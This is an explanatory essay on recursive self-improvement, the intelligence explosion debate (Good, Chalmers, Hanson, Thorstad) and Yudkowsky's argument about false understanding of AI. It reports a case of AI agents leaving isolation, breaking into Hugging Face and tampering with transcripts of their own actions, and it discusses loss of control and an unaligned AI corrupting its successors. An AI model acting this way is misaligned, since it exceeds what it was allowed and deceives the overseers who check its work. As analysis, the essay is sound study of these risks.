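# Recursive self-improvement and the illusion of understanding AI: the arguments and the tests

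## What the dispute is about

Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* opens with a warning about artificial intelligence (AI). Its biggest danger, well ahead of any other, comes from people who "conclude too early" that they understand it. Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, completed the draft in August 2006, and the chapter appeared in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* in 2008.

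The remark is a criticism that applies to a wide range of people. An engineer who is sure that a new system is safe but cannot explain why has concluded too early. Someone who is sure that AI will one day redesign itself, far surpass its makers and escape their control may have done the same. Yudkowsky was closer to the second person than to the first, since he thought machine intelligence would probably make a sudden, large jump.

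### Good's argument

The idea that AI could redesign itself has a standard source, the statistician I. J. Good's paper *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). The argument takes three steps:

1. Suppose someone builds an "ultraintelligent" machine, which Good defined as one that outdoes the cleverest human at every intellectual activity, and by a wide margin.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity. So this machine can design better machines than humans can, which means better than itself, since humans designed it.
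3. The new machine is a better designer still, so the same reasoning applies to it and to each of its successors. Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human beings far behind.

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), restated this to show what an opponent has to deny. His version has three premises: AI will reach roughly human level; soon after, it will surpass the cleverest human; and soon after that, it will be as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise is qualified by "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, a lack of inclination to build such machines, or active prevention. He also noted that the argument assumes there is such a thing as intelligence and that one system can have more of it than another.

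Good's argument depends heavily on its last step, because "better" need not mean much better. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points of ability on some scale, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on, halving each time. Every machine in the series outdoes its designer, as Good's reasoning requires, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. An endless series of improvements is therefore not enough to produce an explosion. The mathematician John von Neumann came close to this point in 1949, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes. He said that below some critical size, machines that build machines produce poorer ones, and that above it the process can become explosive.

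Good wrote that ultraintelligent machines would design all the later ones, "and who am I to guess what principles they will devise?" He nevertheless favoured building the first one early, and thought human survival depended on it. In *Technological Singularity*, the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes Good as saying that the machine would be the last invention humanity need make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to keep it under control. Vinge also quotes his forecast that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build it within the twentieth century.

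### The process, the explosion and the hazard

Good's steps combine some ideas that later writers have separated. *Recursive self-improvement* is a process in which AI systems improve AI systems, and the improved systems are better at making the next improvement. A program that tunes another program to play better chess has not started this process unless the tuned program is also better at tuning. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this requirement to Yudkowsky's early writings, which distinguish a growing capacity to improve from gains on a task.

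According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), the cycle of recursive self-improvement may run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computing hardware together, and a growing share of AI in the work does not by itself show that a sustained cycle exists. The cycle does not require a single program that edits its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses the term very broadly, including for cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, uses it much more narrowly in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) to mean AI that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, and wrote of that stage, "We are not there yet".

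Two people can agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) cite Anthropic's own figures, which show that AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of the company's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. In March 2026, AI did 1% of research and development work with people supervising it only in broad terms, and by August it did 26% that way. This probably counts as an early stage of recursive self-improvement in Ord's usage, but it does not count at all in Anthropic's. One advantage of Ord's wider usage is that it leaves open how the process ends.

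Recursive self-improvement could end in an *intelligence explosion*, in which it speeds up at each round until AI far exceeds human ability. Chan and colleagues describe advances that would otherwise take years arriving in months or less. They think the evidence so far suggests that such an explosion is possible, and that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level that would start one, though they expect newer systems to be close. But the process might instead speed up progress by only a fixed multiple, or its gains might dwindle, as in the series of halved gains. Early success does not show which of these will happen. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) points out that when systems in experiments get better at improving over a few generations, this does not necessarily imply lasting acceleration.

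The two hazards of recursive self-improvement raised most often are that humans lose control of the systems and that society has too little time to react. Scientific American reported in June 2026 that Anthropic was worried about both and believed the world should have the option to slow or pause development. Chan and colleagues add a third hazard, that whoever holds the fastest systems could escape the checks that other states, companies or branches of government now provide.

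An explosion would make all of these more likely, though AI might also speed up safety research, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Control can also fail without an explosion. Ord points out that a single unaligned AI (one with aims its makers did not intend) could deliberately corrupt every system that comes after it, and this would not obviously need to happen fast. Chan and colleagues describe a milder, real case. OpenAI had set roughly 1,200 of its agents to work on cybersecurity tests, each supposedly isolated from the others. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the transcripts of what they had done.

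Researchers' opinions divide along similar lines. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them placed the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The participants agreed that recursive improvement was possible but disagreed about explosive growth, and the academics were more sceptical of it than staff at the leading companies. The interviews can't serve as a poll of the field, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found seven of the 25 participants by searching for papers on this subject.

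### Explaining, predicting and controlling

Whether people are wrong to think they understand AI depends partly on what "understand" means. The word can refer to at least three abilities. One is to *explain* a system mechanistically, by giving a step-by-step causal account of how its parts produce an outcome, rather than reasons to expect that outcome. Another is to *predict* what the system will do, and a third is to *control* it, or get it to do what one wants.

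Prediction, control and explanation do not always go together, as a car ride shows. In his chapter for Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky imagines a friend driving him to the airport through a city he does not know. He cannot predict a single turn, but he can confidently predict that they will end up at the airport. The example can be extended to control and explanation. If the passenger asks for the railway station instead, the car will go there, so he has a good deal of control over a route he could not explain. On an airport bus with a printed map, he could predict every turn but change none of them. The friend can explain each turn afterwards, including a detour around a burst water main that she could not have predicted.

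Good predicted machines far beyond human intelligence but declined to guess the steps that would lead to them. His prediction is like a passenger's confidence that a friend will drive to the airport, even though the passenger can't predict each turn. The passenger is confident because he knows where his friend means to go and has long experience of friends who get there. Yudkowsky accepted at least the first condition, writing that one can predict the consequences of a clever agent's actions only if one knows and understands its goals. Nobody has comparable experience with machines that design their own successors. A defender of Good can reply that general reasons may stand in for experience, and that better designers making better designs is about as solid a general reason as one could ask for. A critic will want to know some of the steps. Much of the disagreement is about how many steps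 one has to know before it is reasonable to be sure of the outcome.

### Errors of confidence

Psychologists say people have an *illusion of explanatory depth* when they think they can explain how something works in more detail than they can, and find out only when they try. For example, a man may be certain he knows how a zip works until someone asks him what the slider does to the teeth and he can't answer.

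Two other terms concern prediction. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, and it rains on about eighty of them, she is well calibrated. *Overconfidence* means giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1, or ranges too narrow, for what the forecaster knows. If she had said 99% on those same days, she would have been overconfident.

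A person can make one of these errors without the other. The passenger may overestimate how well he could explain a gearbox and still accurately estimate his chance of catching his flight. Someone else may admit to having no idea how AI systems work inside and still give a date for their takeover with 95% confidence. An experiment showing that people overestimate their understanding is therefore only indirect evidence about whether they are overconfident in their forecasts.

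A forecast that a technology will never work can be as overconfident as a forecast that it will come in ten years, though people usually use "overconfident" to mean expecting too much too soon. Yudkowsky's example is the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who in 1933 dismissed getting power from atoms as "moonshine". On 2 December 1942, Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear reaction.

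Yudkowsky also provides an example on the other side. Chalmers lists a 1996 article in which Yudkowsky predicted a singularity by 2021 (Chalmers uses "singularity" as another name for an intelligence explosion). Yudkowsky later marked the article obsolete and stopped endorsing the estimate.

Good's forecast for the twentieth century is on the same list, but it is harder to judge. "More probable than not" could mean 55%, and a perfectly calibrated person who says 55% a hundred times will be wrong about forty-five times. We can therefore learn little about Good's skill as a forecaster from one miss, but much more about Rutherford's, because he left no room for error.

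So the charge of false understanding can be made against both sides. It applies to the complacent developer who sees a system behave well in tests and infers that it always will, and equally to anyone who predicts a date and a catastrophe from Good's three steps without asking whether the gains shrink or what the machines would be trying to do. Yudkowsky's chapter contains some of both criticisms. He complained about people who go from what a powerful AI could do to what it will do, and one of his examples was the conclusion that it will wipe out humanity. Being wrongly calm may well be worse than being wrongly alarmed, and that can be a good reason to take precautions, but it isn't evidence about which side understands AI better.

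The dispute has four main positions. Yudkowsky argues that false understanding is the main danger, because people who wrongly believe they know what an AI will do are liable to build it and switch it on. Critics of the singularity hypothesis, among them the philosopher David Thorstad, hold that the self-improvement argument is itself the false understanding, an account of growth whose key steps lack support. Ord, Chan and colleagues, and Yudkowsky in later work on the returns to "cognitive reinvestment", treat self-improvement as something researchers can describe in equations and, with the right data, measure. The fourth position is that nobody knows whether AI will improve itself into something dangerous, and that any sensible plan has to work across a wide range of outcomes.

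## The case that false understanding of AI is the main danger

In the draft of his chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) argued that few people would press a button they knew would cause a global catastrophe, but that people might well press one if they were confident it did something else. To show that false understanding is the main danger, he also had to show that people are especially prone to such mistaken confidence about AI, and that an AI could be powerful enough for the mistake to cause a catastrophe.

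### Broken promises

Yudkowsky's evidence that people are prone to false understanding of AI is the reputation the field had in 2006 for promising a great deal and delivering little. Most observers concluded that AI is hard. Yudkowsky agreed, but he didn't think the difficulty explained the reputation. Building a star out of hydrogen is also difficult, yet stellar astronomers have no reputation for promising to build stars and failing. He inferred that, for some reason, people very easily come to think they know far more about AI than they do.

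AI researchers' broken promises could come from salesmanship rather than false beliefs. Researchers who want grants have a reason to promise more than they privately expect, whereas an astronomer gains nothing by promising to build a star. The comparison with astronomy therefore can't show which explanation is right. But Yudkowsky also proposed a mechanism that would give false beliefs even to people with no reason to exaggerate.

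### Predicting a mind by imagining oneself in its place

The explanation for this false understanding comes from evolution. Suppose an adaptation needs ten genes working together, and half the population carries each gene, independently of the others. Only one individual in 1,024 would have the whole set, too few for natural selection to build on. Complex machinery can therefore evolve in a sexually reproducing species only if nearly everyone already has the parts. Yudkowsky concluded from this that all human brains share the same basic design. That makes it sensible to predict other people by asking what we would do in their place. Our ancestors never met a powerful intelligence that wasn't human, so they never needed another method.

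Yudkowsky thought that people use their own minds to predict other minds even where this doesn't work. His example is the old science fiction magazine cover on which a giant insect carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist presumably found the woman attractive himself and never considered whether an insect would. Defending the cover by saying that an advanced alien would re-engineer itself to prefer soft skin repeats the mistake, because an insect that likes hard shells has no reason to want that change. Yudkowsky thought the word "intelligence" has a similar effect. People who know only that a machine is called intelligent still make predictions about it, even though two AI designs might differ from each other more than a human differs from a petunia.

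For experimental support he cited *Conceptualizing a Nonnatural Entity* (Barrett and Keil, 1996), which studied how university students think about God. Nearly all the students who filled in a questionnaire agreed that God can do many things at once. The students also listened to eight short stories and had about two seconds to judge whether each of a series of statements had been in the story. In one story, God is answering a prayer elsewhere when a boy trapped in a river starts to pray, and God soon frees him. A student who imagines God doing one thing at a time will tend to "remember" that God finished the first prayer before turning to the boy, which the story never mentions. The students judged only 38.8% of such statements correctly, compared with 86.2% of statements about plain facts of the story.

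Another 15 students heard almost the same stories with a computer called Uncomp in place of God. Uncomp consisted of tiny sensors and effectors covering the whole Earth. It had no central processor, never moved, and could act in many places at once. Fourteen of the students then got every question right on a quiz about this description, and the other missed one. Even so, the students scored 49.1% on statements that tested whether they had pictured Uncomp as humanlike, against 81.5% on plain facts, and some recalled Uncomp moving. Yudkowsky concluded that people who consciously believe an AI is unlike a human still picture it as humanlike.

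The study gives this conclusion only modest support. Guessing would have produced a score of 50%, which Barrett and Keil also expected from someone with no usable concept. Students who heard about God scored clearly below 50%, but those who heard about Uncomp did not, so the Uncomp group may just have been confused. Barrett and Keil thought Uncomp was probably too new and complicated for most students to apply in the stories, and that the students may have fallen back on a human model because it was easier. The researchers had included the computer mainly to check whether the wording of the stories was causing the result for God.

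The errors were also about where Uncomp was and how many things it could attend to, whereas Yudkowsky's argument is mostly about what an AI would want. The mistake seems partly correctable, since accuracy rose to 47.3% when Barrett and Keil asked a third group to reflect on their beliefs about God before hearing the stories. The experiment does support the claim that people can pass a test on a strange mind and then fail to use what they know a few minutes later.

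### Engineers and alchemists

If introspection can't tell us what an AI will do, we need another way to predict it. Yudkowsky pointed out that the problem has no general solution, since no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it performs multiplication. Engineers can still make chips that multiply reliably, because they choose a design they understand and never have to predict an arbitrary program. Similarly, a civil engineer needs only one bridge design that will hold a 30-ton lorry, not a way to tell which of all possible structures would. She can also leave a safety margin, so that she only has to know the bridge will hold at least 30 tons.

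Alchemists expected some sequence of chemicals to turn lead into gold, but they couldn't say how much gold a given amount of lead would make, or why the same sequence shouldn't turn gold into lead. Yudkowsky worried that believing a good story feels the same as rigorous understanding to the person who has it, because people don't instinctively tell the two apart.

He therefore thought the task was to find a particular design whose good effects someone could justify in advance, a project he called Friendly AI. He considered it a mistake to ask what "AIs" in general will do. In the disaster scenario he described, programmers keep adding algorithms that work, much as evolution accumulated useful mutations, until they have an intelligent program that none of them understands deeply. They expect it to be friendly anyway, without a clear idea of what would make it friendly or even what they mean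 by the word.

Yudkowsky argued in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, that not knowing how to build a friendly AI isn't deadly by itself, provided you know that you don't know. An engineer who isn't sure her bridge is sound will keep traffic off it, but if she wrongly believes it is sound, she has no reason to.

The argument assumes that people who know they don't understand AI will hold back. But a company could admit that it can't explain its system and launch it anyway, because it expects a rival to launch something worse or thinks the benefits justify the risk. The main danger would then be competition or recklessness, and correcting everyone's beliefs about AI would not remove it. Yudkowsky did limit his claim to ignorance "by itself", which allows for such cases. But the more common they are, the harder it is to defend the claim that false understanding is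 by far the greatest danger.

Yudkowsky held pessimists to the same standard. He used the term "Giant Cheesecake Fallacy" for the inference that a powerful AI will do something because it could. A superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, but it might have no motive to. He thought people made the same leap when they concluded that AI will wipe out humanity, save millions of lives with new medicine, or take every job. He saw the same error in the claim that friendly AI is impossible because any clever machine could rewrite its own code. He replied that he wouldn't want to take a pill that made him enjoy murder, even if he could, because he currently prefers that people not die.

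Yudkowsky's own prediction of danger therefore needs a motive too. In the chapter, he supposes that a powerful AI has some target, that it rearranges matter on a large scale to reach it, and that nobody has specified the target so as to protect people. The AI would then destroy them without hatred, because it had another use for their atoms. This avoids the fallacy but leaves open how likely engineers are to build such an AI. That most possible minds would be indifferent to humans doesn't settle this, because engineers don't pick minds at random, and Yudkowsky himself warned against generalising over all possible minds. He needs a reason to expect well-meaning engineers to build something other than what they intended. He meant his story about tanks, discussed below, to illustrate one.

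### Why a slow approach could end abruptly

The other half of the argument is about power. Yudkowsky thought that people underestimate AI because the word "intelligence" makes them think of the differences between humans, from a village idiot to Einstein. On a scale that starts with an amoeba, that range is very small. An AI that climbed this scale at a steady pace would look stupid for a very long time, then pass quickly from the village idiot to Einstein, and it would have no particular reason to stop there.

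Recursive self-improvement could make AI's intelligence grow even faster. Humans use the knowledge they have accumulated to discover more, but as Yudkowsky notes in his chapter, they do so with much the same brain they had ten thousand years ago. An AI that redesigned itself would be improving the system that makes its discoveries.

To show how such a process could change suddenly, he compared it with Fermi's 1942 reactor, a pile of graphite and uranium under the stands of a Chicago sports ground. The pile's behavior depends mainly on its multiplication factor, *k*, the average number of neutrons from one splitting atom that go on to split another. A single neutron leads to *k* neutrons in the next generation, *k*² in the one after, and so on. If *k* is below 1, the total 1 + *k* + *k*² + … comes to 1/(1 − *k*), which is about 1,700 neutrons when *k* is 0.9994. At 1.0006 the total has no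 limit, and the number of neutrons doubles roughly every 1,150 generations.

Yudkowsky's *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), an essay from his long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, reports that Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach the threshold between its 56th and 57th layers. With layer 57 in place, he had the last control rod drawn out in stages. Each time, the radiation rose and then levelled off, once at exactly the level he had predicted. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the radiation would not level off. The neutron intensity then doubled every two minutes for 28 minutes, a rise of about 16,000-fold. Anyone extrapolating from the earlier trials would have expected another plateau.

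The same arithmetic applies to a series of redesigns in which each gain is half the previous one. The factor is 0.5, so the total gain is finite. If AI progress has a factor that is slowly rising, several bursts of improvement might stop before one that continues, and the early failures would be no guide to what came next.

The comparison may only partly hold. One neutron is much like another, but an AI can't apply the same improvement to the same code twice. It has to invent a new one each time, as Yudkowsky acknowledged. If the easy improvements come first, the factor may fall with every round. So the pile shows that steady progress could hide a threshold, but it isn't evidence that AI has one or is near it.

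One commenter on the essay thought the Fermi story counted against Yudkowsky, because Fermi had used a strong model to make a precise prediction. In the debate, Hanson was the one with a model, which by the commenter's summary gave Yudkowsky's scenario a probability of less than 10%, while Yudkowsky mostly warned that models can fail. Another commenter replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism he could test, whereas Hanson had only drawn a rough line through a few historical events. But this second commenter also thought that Yudkowsky had yet to produce a mathematical model of his own, which he later attempted in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. Without one, he was asking people to take the possibility of a jump seriously but gave them no way to calculate its probability. Yudkowsky is fairly open about this in the chapter, where he expects a jump but refuses to give narrow confidence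 intervals and wants a plan that would do no harm if the jump never came.

### Neural networks and the charge of alchemy

Later progress in AI has weakened Yudkowsky's example of modern alchemy. He wrote that some early researchers had believed a layered neural network trained by backpropagation would be "intelligent", and he attributed this belief to wishful thinking. Backpropagation works backwards from the error in a network's output to find how much each connection contributed to it, then adjusts each connection slightly to reduce the error. The Claude, GPT and Gemini models are layered networks trained this way.

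Yudkowsky's defenders can say that he was criticising the researchers' reasons and not the method itself. People can believe something true on poor grounds, and nobody at the time could have explained why a bigger network with more data would learn to write programs. But the comparison with alchemy suggests that he doubted the method too, because alchemy doesn't work. He also wrote in a June 2006 email to the AI researcher Bill Hibbard that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, was not "adequate to intelligence" according to his own model of intelligence (Yudkowsky, 2006). Companies now use it alongside backpropagation to train their leading systems. *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, a much later critique, reports that he apparently still doubted that the methods behind ChatGPT would scale to general intelligence, though he thought the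 money flowing into AI might produce a method that did.

Yudkowsky misjudged the method, and arguably decided too early that he understood what wouldn't work. But the method succeeded in a way that resembles what he feared. Engineers choose a network's layout and its training data, and training then sets billions of numbers that nobody picked and nobody can fully interpret. This is closer to how evolution accumulates useful accidents than to how engineers design a bridge. Yudkowsky deserves less credit as a forecaster of methods, but the episode supports his fear that people could build capable systems without understanding them.

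It also lets his opponents reasonably ask whether engineers could get friendliness without understanding it, if they could get intelligence that way. One answer is that training corrects only the errors that show up in training. Unlike a wrong sum, which shows up at once, a wrong aim may produce the right behaviour until circumstances change.

### Tanks and smiley faces

Yudkowsky illustrated this with a story. The US Army wanted a neural network that could spot camouflaged tanks. Researchers trained one on 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone until it sorted all of them correctly. But the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather.

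Yudkowsky noted that the tank story might be apocryphal and that he could find no first-hand report of it. *Machine learning and unintended consequences* includes an email from Ed Fredkin, who traced the story to a talk he had heard in Los Angeles about half a century earlier. As Fredkin remembered it, he had suggested the weather as the explanation from the audience, and the tanks were in the sunny picture. Gwern notes that what the network had really learned "varies in the telling". The story helps explain a kind of error, but it isn't evidence of how common that error is.

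The chapter used it against a proposal Hibbard published in 2001. He wanted machines to learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and engineers then to build the result into more powerful machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky asked whether a superintelligence with these values might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

Hibbard (2006) objected on a public mailing list that he had never proposed to use the Army's kind of network. By 2004 he had also changed his design so that machines would keep learning what human happiness is, with people's agreement as the reward for getting it right. His *Reply to AIRisk* (2006) also calls the scenario contradictory, because it requires a machine that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but can't tell a smiley face from a human face.

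Yudkowsky (2006) replied that the problem was general to this style of learning and that more intelligence wouldn't fix it. He explained this more fully in the June email in which he dismissed reinforcement learning. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles labelled "plus" and some dogs, cats and boats labelled "minus". The rule "a smiling human" fits all of them, and so does "anything shaped like a smile". When the system later encounters a molecular smiley face, it can easily tell it from a human face, but neither that difference nor the training examples determine which label it should get. An early version of the system can't make molecular smiley faces, so nobody gets the chance to correct it.

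In his last reply, Hibbard pointed out that people agree almost unanimously about what is human. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind rewarded for agreeing with people will learn to classify as they do. Yudkowsky had already suggested that this could go wrong, because the machine might build tiny speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" and count their noise as agreement.

Hibbard was right that a capable machine can learn what people mean. Current language models can explain that a smiley face is not a happy person. This doesn't answer Yudkowsky's objection, because he had granted that a superintelligence could tell the two apart but doubted that the human concept would guide its actions. Hibbard's best answer is continual correction, and how well that works depends largely on how fast systems improve. If they improve gradually, people can catch a misplaced aim while the damage is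 still minor, but if they improve suddenly, the first serious error may come from a machine that no longer accepts correction. Yudkowsky's case about friendliness therefore depends heavily on his case about thresholds.

He also accused Hibbard of predicting the machine's behavior by imagining himself in its place. He admitted that he had made a similar mistake for years, judging a machine stupid by how far it strayed from what he wanted. When asked about his earlier proposals for friendly AI, he couldn't think offhand of any he would still call correct.

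### The argument in 2025

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the book's online supplement, returns to Fermi's reactor with a different emphasis. By modern standards the experiment was alarming. The reactor was in the middle of a city without a containment building, and high school dropouts earning money before military service had stacked its bricks. The experiment went well because Fermi knew the rules in advance. He knew that some neutrons emerge late, and that this keeps the reaction slow enough to control. He also knew that pushing the multiplication factor about 0.65% past the threshold would cause an explosion, and he stopped at 0.06%.

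Yudkowsky and Soares concede that Fermi might have been wrong. In the Castle Bravo test, physicists with a good theory of nuclear weapons set off a bomb three times as powerful as they expected, because they had assumed that one form of lithium in it was inert. But Yudkowsky and Soares think the situation demanded Fermi's level of understanding, and that inspectors and safety manuals would have been little help without it. They consider AI researchers "very, very far" from modelling AI even a fraction as well.

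The supplement then presents an imagined dialogue about the pile without a Fermi, between a worried man and a complacent one. The complacent man doesn't claim to understand the bricks, but he says that every such process has a limit somewhere and that there is no need to worry while scientists disagree about where the danger lies. The worried man answers that the limit may be very high, and that disagreement among the experts is a sign that nobody knows enough to continue. This extends the 2008 argument from people who wrongly believe that an AI will be friendly to people who admit they don't know and carry on anyway. It therefore partly answers the objection about companies that build in spite of their doubts.

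The complacent man's arguments are weak, though. A better opponent would ask how the worried man knows that this process can explode. He answers that every model he has of the bricks includes a critical threshold. That is a fair reply about uranium, but models of AI differ, and in some of them the gains dwindle. Elsewhere in the supplement, *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* suggests that AIs may be missing one component, such as long-term memory, and could improve abruptly once someone supplies it. It also predicts that progress will be choppy and hard to forecast, even if none of its comparisons with human evolution hold up. That is a reason to distrust forecasts of smooth progress, including those that end in disaster.

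It is also hard to reconcile with the certainty of the book's title. If nobody understands these systems, we should be very uncertain about what they will do. Yudkowsky and Soares could appeal to the passenger who knows he will reach the airport without knowing the turns, but the passenger knows where the driver wants to go. To predict that everyone dies, they need to know that nearly every goal an AI might plausibly end up with would be fatal to humans. In a blog post on the book, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says he is much less confident of the outcome than they are. He doesn't know whether an AI's goals are independent of its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice. If training tends to give more capable systems more humane goals, ignorance of how they work is still a good reason for caution, but it doesn't imply that everyone dies.

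## The case that the self-improvement argument is itself a false understanding

In most predictions of an intelligence explosion, a machine becomes a good enough designer to improve itself, and some time later it is far beyond any human. Critics say that the people who make these predictions can't describe what happens in between, and don't notice this because the story is so easy to follow. If so, these people resemble Yudkowsky's alchemists, who were sure that lead would turn into gold but couldn't say how much gold they would get.

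The philosopher Colin Allen made this complaint about Yudkowsky himself in 2012, in a commentary on a version of Yudkowsky's chapter published in the collection *Singularity Hypotheses*. Allen objected that Yudkowsky asks readers to "flash forward" to a superhumanly intelligent AI without giving any clue how it got there. He thought the omission mattered for safety because the risks depend on the route. A superhuman AI descended from self-driving cars might be dangerous in different ways from one descended from military robots. Because engineers work by modifying, testing and refining inherited designs, Allen also wanted to know which existing designs Yudkowsky had in mind.

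In the passage Allen quotes, Yudkowsky supposed that a superhuman AI existed in order to ask what it would do with the aims it had learned. That is reasonable, just as an engineer can ask whether a bridge would survive a flood without saying where the water would come from. But Yudkowsky also expected a large jump in AI's abilities, and to support that prediction he needs to explain some of the steps. His comparison with Fermi's reactor shows how a process can change suddenly when one improvement leads to more than one other, but it doesn't show what an AI would change about itself or how many further changes each one would make possible.

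### Tools that improve tools

The economist Robin Hanson had pressed Yudkowsky on the same gap in 2008, in blog posts later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine a venture capitalist reading a business plan from UberTool, a company with a set of tools that are useful for improving one another. The company plans to improve the tools in secret, use the better versions to improve them again, and repeat this until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince the investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

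Tools that help people improve other tools are very common, but by Hanson's count no more than three bursts of such improvement have ever substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. The closest thing to UberTool he knew of was Douglas Engelbart's laboratory. Engelbart proposed in 1962 to use computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools, and in 1968 his team showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He saw earlier than almost anyone what computers could do for the people who design them, and his skilled team worked on it for years. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. The tools they built don't seem to have made the team radically more productive, even at improving those tools.

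Hanson doubted that Engelbart would have gained much from travelling forward in time to see a modern computer. He thought most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. He asked why a small team of AIs, or a single AI, should be any different.

Hanson was also applying a general rule, which he used as the title of a post, "Test Near, Apply Far". He held that because it is easy to invent a new concept but hard to tell whether it is any good, we should reason about an unfamiliar future with abstractions that have already worked on cases where we have data. Economists can check the idea of mutual improvement among tools against farming, industry and Engelbart's laboratory. Yudkowsky's concept of self-improvement had not been tested this way, because nobody had watched a system redesign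 whatever does its thinking and measured the gain.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", his term for how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further work or changes its structure. He thought this was partly why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. A researcher who uses a mouse and hypertext still has the same brain, whereas an AI that redesigns itself changes the system doing the designing. Hanson replied that he wasn't sure he understood the term, and that he didn't see why AIs would gain more from their earlier successes than human teams with tools do.

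Yudkowsky's distinction is sensible and explains why Engelbart's team failed, but he applied it after the fact. To forecast with recursivity, he would have to measure it in several cases and show that the more recursive ones grew faster. Fermi did something like this when he checked his predictions below the threshold before relying on them above it.

Hanson's rule can also mislead. Someone in 1700 who relied only on the growth rates of farming societies would not have predicted the industrial revolution. Three changes in the world's growth rate are also little evidence for judging a fourth.

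### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

Chalmers supplied some of the missing steps. His three premises have AI reaching about human level, then "AI+", which is more intelligent than any human, and then something far beyond that. He put the first stage within centuries and each later one within decades of the one before, as long as nothing got in the way. He chose these periods to be conservative, and they are much longer than most believers in an intelligence explosion expect.

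He gave two arguments for the first premise. The first is that the brain is a machine, so engineers should eventually be able to imitate its workings closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, which suggests that people, who have foresight, could produce it faster.

The second premise depends on what Chalmers called an "extendible" method, one that engineers can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children creates human-level intelligence, but it isn't obviously extendible, since getting better at reproducing doesn't make the children more intelligent. Copying a brain more accurately isn't obviously extendible either, because a perfect copy is only as intelligent as the original. Computer programs and learning algorithms, by contrast, can nearly always be improved.

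The third premise is Good's. If the first AI+ is 10% more intelligent than its human designers, and every machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, then the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as those designers. By fixing the ratio, Chalmers ruled out the series of halved gains that would make Good's conclusion fail, but he then needed a reason to think the ratio would hold.

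Chalmers called this assumption the proportionality thesis, which holds that a designer that is some percentage more intelligent is at least that percentage better at designing intelligent systems. He knew it was the crucial step and listed diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an explosion. His evidence against them was brief. He thought that a 10% gain would, if anything, lead to breakthroughs worth more than 10%, and noted that a relatively small gap in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person had made the difference between a computer and "nothing of importance".

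Faster hardware could add a second kind of explosion. Suppose each machine needs two years of its own working time to design a successor that is 10% more intelligent and runs twice as fast. The first design takes two calendar years, the next one year, and the next six months. The total never exceeds four years, however many generations there are. Chalmers accepted that physics rules out an infinite series, but he saw no reason to think human thought is anywhere near the physical limits.

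Chalmers also had an answer for people who deny that intelligence is a single thing. The argument can use another ability, such as programming, as long as better programmers can make proportionately better programmers. An explosion in programming ability would matter to the rest of us if other abilities, such as doing science or waging war, rose with it. Chalmers left open how closely these abilities would be linked.

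### Whether the growth would last

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) makes the most detailed case against the third premise. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence exists and that AI may come close to the human level. He then objects that the Turing example is a single observation from the earliest days of computing, when easy discoveries were still plentiful. An intelligence explosion requires proportionality to hold through a long series of redesigns, which one observation can't show.

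Thorstad also points out that Chalmers's example conflates intelligence with design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer. It also isn't obvious that Turing's machines could design anything. Both objections are convincing, and they leave the most important step of Chalmers's argument with very little support.

An explosion also needs much faster growth than people may realise. If intelligence grew by 2% a year, it would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. If it doubled every two years, it would still take 20 years. Most models of an explosion therefore use *hyperbolic* growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity grows. In a model that Thorstad takes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

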